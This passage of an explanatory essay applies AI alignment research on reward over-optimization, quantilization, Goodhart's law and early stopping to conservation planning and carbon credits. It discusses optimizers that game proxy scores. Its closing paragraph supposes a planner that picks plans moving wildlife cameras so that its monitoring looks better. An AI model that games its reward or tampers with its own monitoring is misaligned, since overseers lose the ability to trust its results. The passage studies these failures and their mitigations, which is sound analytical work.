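Training AI systems against several judges at once has had similar limits. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced but did not eliminate over-optimization, because the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), longer training kept raising the combined score while accuracy on maths problems fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that developers often build all the reward models from the same base model.

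Eisenstein and colleagues got better results when the reward models differed from the earliest stage of training. Conservation planners could similarly use maps built from different records and climate models, instead of running more statistical analyses on the same data.

### Planning for the worst outcomes

A standard error says little about a plan that usually works but occasionally fails badly. Financial analysts measure this risk with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst cases:

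CVaR at 25% = average of the worst quarter of outcomes

Cho and Hanson, in *robust.prioritizr*, offer this measure in software for choosing reserves, alongside two other rules. Suppose a species needs 30% of its range in reserves, and an agency tests two plans against eight equally likely climate futures:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the eight futures (%) | 12, 28, 33, 35, 36, 38, 40, 41 | 29, 31, 32, 32, 33, 33, 34, 34 |
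| Average | 32.9 | 32.3 |
| Reaches 30% in every future? | No | No |
| Reaches 30% in at least three-quarters of them? | Yes | Yes |
| Average of the worst quarter is at least 30%? | No (20) | Yes (30) |

Plan A has the better average, and it passes the three-quarters rule because that rule doesn't measure how badly a plan fails. CVaR rules it out because of the future with 12% coverage. A requirement that a plan succeed in every future can be impossible to meet, since some species may lose all their habitat in the region whatever the agency protects.

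Cho and Hanson applied the rules to 872 species in Victoria, Australia, under four climate scenarios. Their robust plans met conservation targets across the scenarios better than conventional plans did. They argue that discounting by standard errors can fail when the scenarios form separate clusters, because it assumes a normal distribution. CVaR assumes no particular distribution, but it needs a list of futures that includes the dangerous ones. Too few scenarios also make risk estimates unreliable, as *Managing risk and uncertainty in systematic conservation planning with insufficient information* (2021) explains for a related method from finance.

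### Training a planner on bad episodes

In experiments with 583 marine species around New Zealand, Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried to make the reserve planner CAPTAIN more cautious in this way. Reinforcement learning often uses a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. A standard critic predicts only the average, but they trained theirs to predict the full range of returns. A return is the total reward in an episode, or simulated run. In a further version, they trained the planner only on the 25% of episodes with the worst ecological outcomes.

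They drew a new pattern and strength of disturbance for each episode so that the episodes would differ, and tested every planner on ten such draws.

| Training method | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
| CAPTAIN's earlier method | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| New method, critic predicts the average | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
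| New method, critic predicts the full range | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Same, trained on the worst 25% of episodes | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

*Number of species in each category at the end of the simulation. All the planners chose 50 cells at a time.*

Predicting the full range of outcomes seems to have improved on predicting the average, but CAPTAIN's earlier method did about as well without modelling the range. Quintero Ossa and colleagues conclude that training on the worst episodes did not help. The run trained that way had ten fewer species in the two milder categories but two more listed as Endangered. Each result comes from a single training run, and the worst-episode version also used twice as many episodes per update, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

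The main problem was that each planner produced the same counts in all ten draws, because the disturbance was too mild to move any species into a different category. With only one climate future as well, the worst quarter of episodes looked much like the average. The planner also chose cells partly at random during training, so some of its worst episodes may have reflected unlucky choices rather than harsh conditions.

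Quintero Ossa and colleagues expect the method to become useful with several climate scenarios and stronger disturbance. That seems plausible, but it would still prepare the planner only for risks included in the simulator. Every episode used the same habitat maps, so training on bad episodes could not make the planner account for errors in those maps.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilization is a way to limit the damage from errors that nobody can locate. It needs a trusted source of ordinary options, such as plans that experienced managers might draw up. The planner ranks these by score, discards all but the top fraction f, and picks one of the rest at random. *Embedded Agency* gives the guarantee:

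expected overestimate ≤ c ÷ f

Here c is the average overestimate across the ordinary options. If c is 2 points, a choice from the top 10% is overestimated by at most 20 points on average, and a choice from the top 1% by at most 200. The limit covers the worst case, in which all the error is in the top options. The idea comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her work.

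*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of the problem that quantilization addresses. Two ordinary options each come up 49% of the time, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. A third comes up only 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the top score, 0.64. Applying quantilization to these numbers gives:

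| Options kept | Chance of the flawed option | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection beats both no selection and maximisation. But the score improves all the way down the table, so a manager who didn't know the true values would have no obvious reason to stop at 50%.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a related method for language models, which limits how much more likely any answer can become relative to a reference model. The limit is roughly the highest possible reward divided by the strength of a penalty. With a highest reward of 10 and a penalty strength of 2, no answer becomes more than about five times as likely. With the more common kind of penalty, the increase can be exponential in that ratio, up to about 148 times for the same numbers.

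Conservation agencies would struggle to find a trusted source of plans. They could use past reserves, but governments have tended to put those on steep, remote land. If the score is hectares protected, the highest-scoring tenth of ordinary plans may be mostly large reserves that prevent little clearing. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a planner picks from the top 10% ten times in a row, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times more likely than it would be by chance.

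### Stopping early

An agency can stop a program before it maximizes the score, instead of choosing among finished plans. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated goals and proxies. In 19.3% of their experiments, stronger optimization first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

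They treat the goal and the proxy as arrows. At an angle of 0° the two rank all strategies identically, and at 90° they are unrelated. If the angle is at most θ, the program should stop when:

gain in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < sin(θ) × fastest possible gain

Early on, the program can make almost whichever changes raise the proxy most, and the goal usually improves too. Once it reaches a limit, such as a budget, that limit restricts which changes it can make. Each change then raises the proxy less and may lead away from the goal.

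The same geometry applies to the manager who wants carbon, birds and clean water but rewards a program only for carbon and birds. The angle between the goal and the proxy is about 35°.

| Angle the manager assumes | Carbon + birds at the stopping point | Total of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50° | 26.8 | 49.3 |
| 35° | 34 | 51 |
| 20° | 39.1 | 49.2 |
| 0° (no early stop) | 41.6 | 41.6 |

*The total at the start is 47.*

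With the right angle, the program stops at the best possible total. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops the program as soon as continuing could set back any goal within the assumed angle, even if continuing would still advance most of them. Too large an angle only loses some of the benefit, while one that is too small can lead to a result as bad as with no rule.

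A conservation agency rarely knows this angle. Maier and colleagues think nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they conclude that optimization needs a limit in principle. But a fixed limit can stop optimization that is still working. In *EvalStop* (2026), a study of language-model training, stopping every run at a set point halted 64.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on an outside evaluation halted only 1.5% of them, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were over-optimizing.

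*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent results. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero is a warning. An agency could do something similar by restoring land in stages and counting birds before it approves the next stage. This would work for wildlife that responds within a few years, but not for beetles that need century-old trees.

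### Deducting carbon credits

A crediting scheme can also allow for uncertainty by issuing fewer credits than a project's estimated saving would earn. This works for an average project if the errors average zero, but sellers decide whether to join after seeing their own estimates.

Suppose every forest in a region would really save 10 tonnes per hectare, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The scheme deducts 20% from every estimate.

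| Forests that join | Average estimate | Credits after the 20% deduction | Deduction that would remove the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 8 | 0% |
| Half with the highest estimates | 14.0 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Top 10% | 18.8 | 15.0 | 47% |
| Top 1% | 23.3 | 18.7 | 57% |

*Tonnes per hectare.*

A deduction that looks generous for the whole region leaves the top tenth with 50% too many credits. The right deduction depends on how selective the sellers are, which the regulator may not know. Raising the deduction can make selection worse, because owners with accurate estimates are likely to leave before those with inflated ones.

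A developer who chooses among many forecasts creates the same problem within a single project. For errors that average zero and have no heavy tail, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate of the winning option is at most:

standard deviation of the error × √(2 × natural logarithm of the number of options)

With a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, the limit is 10.7 tonnes for ten forecasts and 18.6 tonnes for a thousand. A deduction based on this formula would have to grow with the number of forecasts the developer tried, which only the developer knows.

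Shrinking every estimate towards a regional average would reduce what sellers gain from chance errors in their favour. But California's regional averages attracted owners who knew that the average was wrong for their land in a way that benefited them. Issuing credits after the fact, using comparison sites that the seller can't choose, addresses the problem more directly because it gives sellers less opportunity to select favourable errors.

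When deductions depend on the size of the uncertainty, sellers gain by measuring more carefully, which is an advantage over a flat rate. But sellers also gain by reporting less uncertainty than there is. A seller might include the sampling error from tree plots, which is easy to calculate, and leave out doubts about the baseline, which are often larger.

### Errors outside the model

These methods work best against regressional failure, because an agency can estimate measurement error by surveying the same site twice. Shrinkage then corrects the agency's expectation and sometimes its choice. Errors that the agency has not thought to include are harder to handle.

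Objectives that account for uncertainty often don't protect against extremal failure. In the example of the two imaginary countries, the ecologists' straight line predicted 148 species at 200 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but the true number was 60 in one country and 88 in the other. If the slope has a standard error of 0.05 species per tonne, a lower bound two standard errors below the prediction is still about 133 species. The bound is too high because the calculation allows for error in the slope but assumes that the relationship is a straight line.

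Lower bounds would not have prevented the failure at Lake Malawi either. If the value of built area were much less certain than that of crops, the planner might have switched to crops, but without the spatial terms it would still have converted everything it could to one use. Its model could not represent a value that falls as the area grows. Quantilization is more likely to help here, because ordinary land-use plans rarely convert a whole landscape.

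Causal failure can occur even when there is no uncertainty in the metric, as with the forester's nest boxes. A planner would need to be uncertain about causes, for example by allowing that nests in boxes may not be evidence about the trees. Somebody has to think of that possibility first, or let the planner learn it from experiments.

A fixed discount gives adversaries another rule to exploit. Randomness is harder to exploit, and it can also restrain a planner that might interfere with its own monitoring. Suppose one in every thousand ordinary plans moves the lynx cameras to busy trails, and those plans always get the highest scores. A planner that picks at random from the top 10% of plans would choose one of them 1% of the time, one that picks at random from the top 1% would do so 10% of the time, and one that maximises the count would do so every time.
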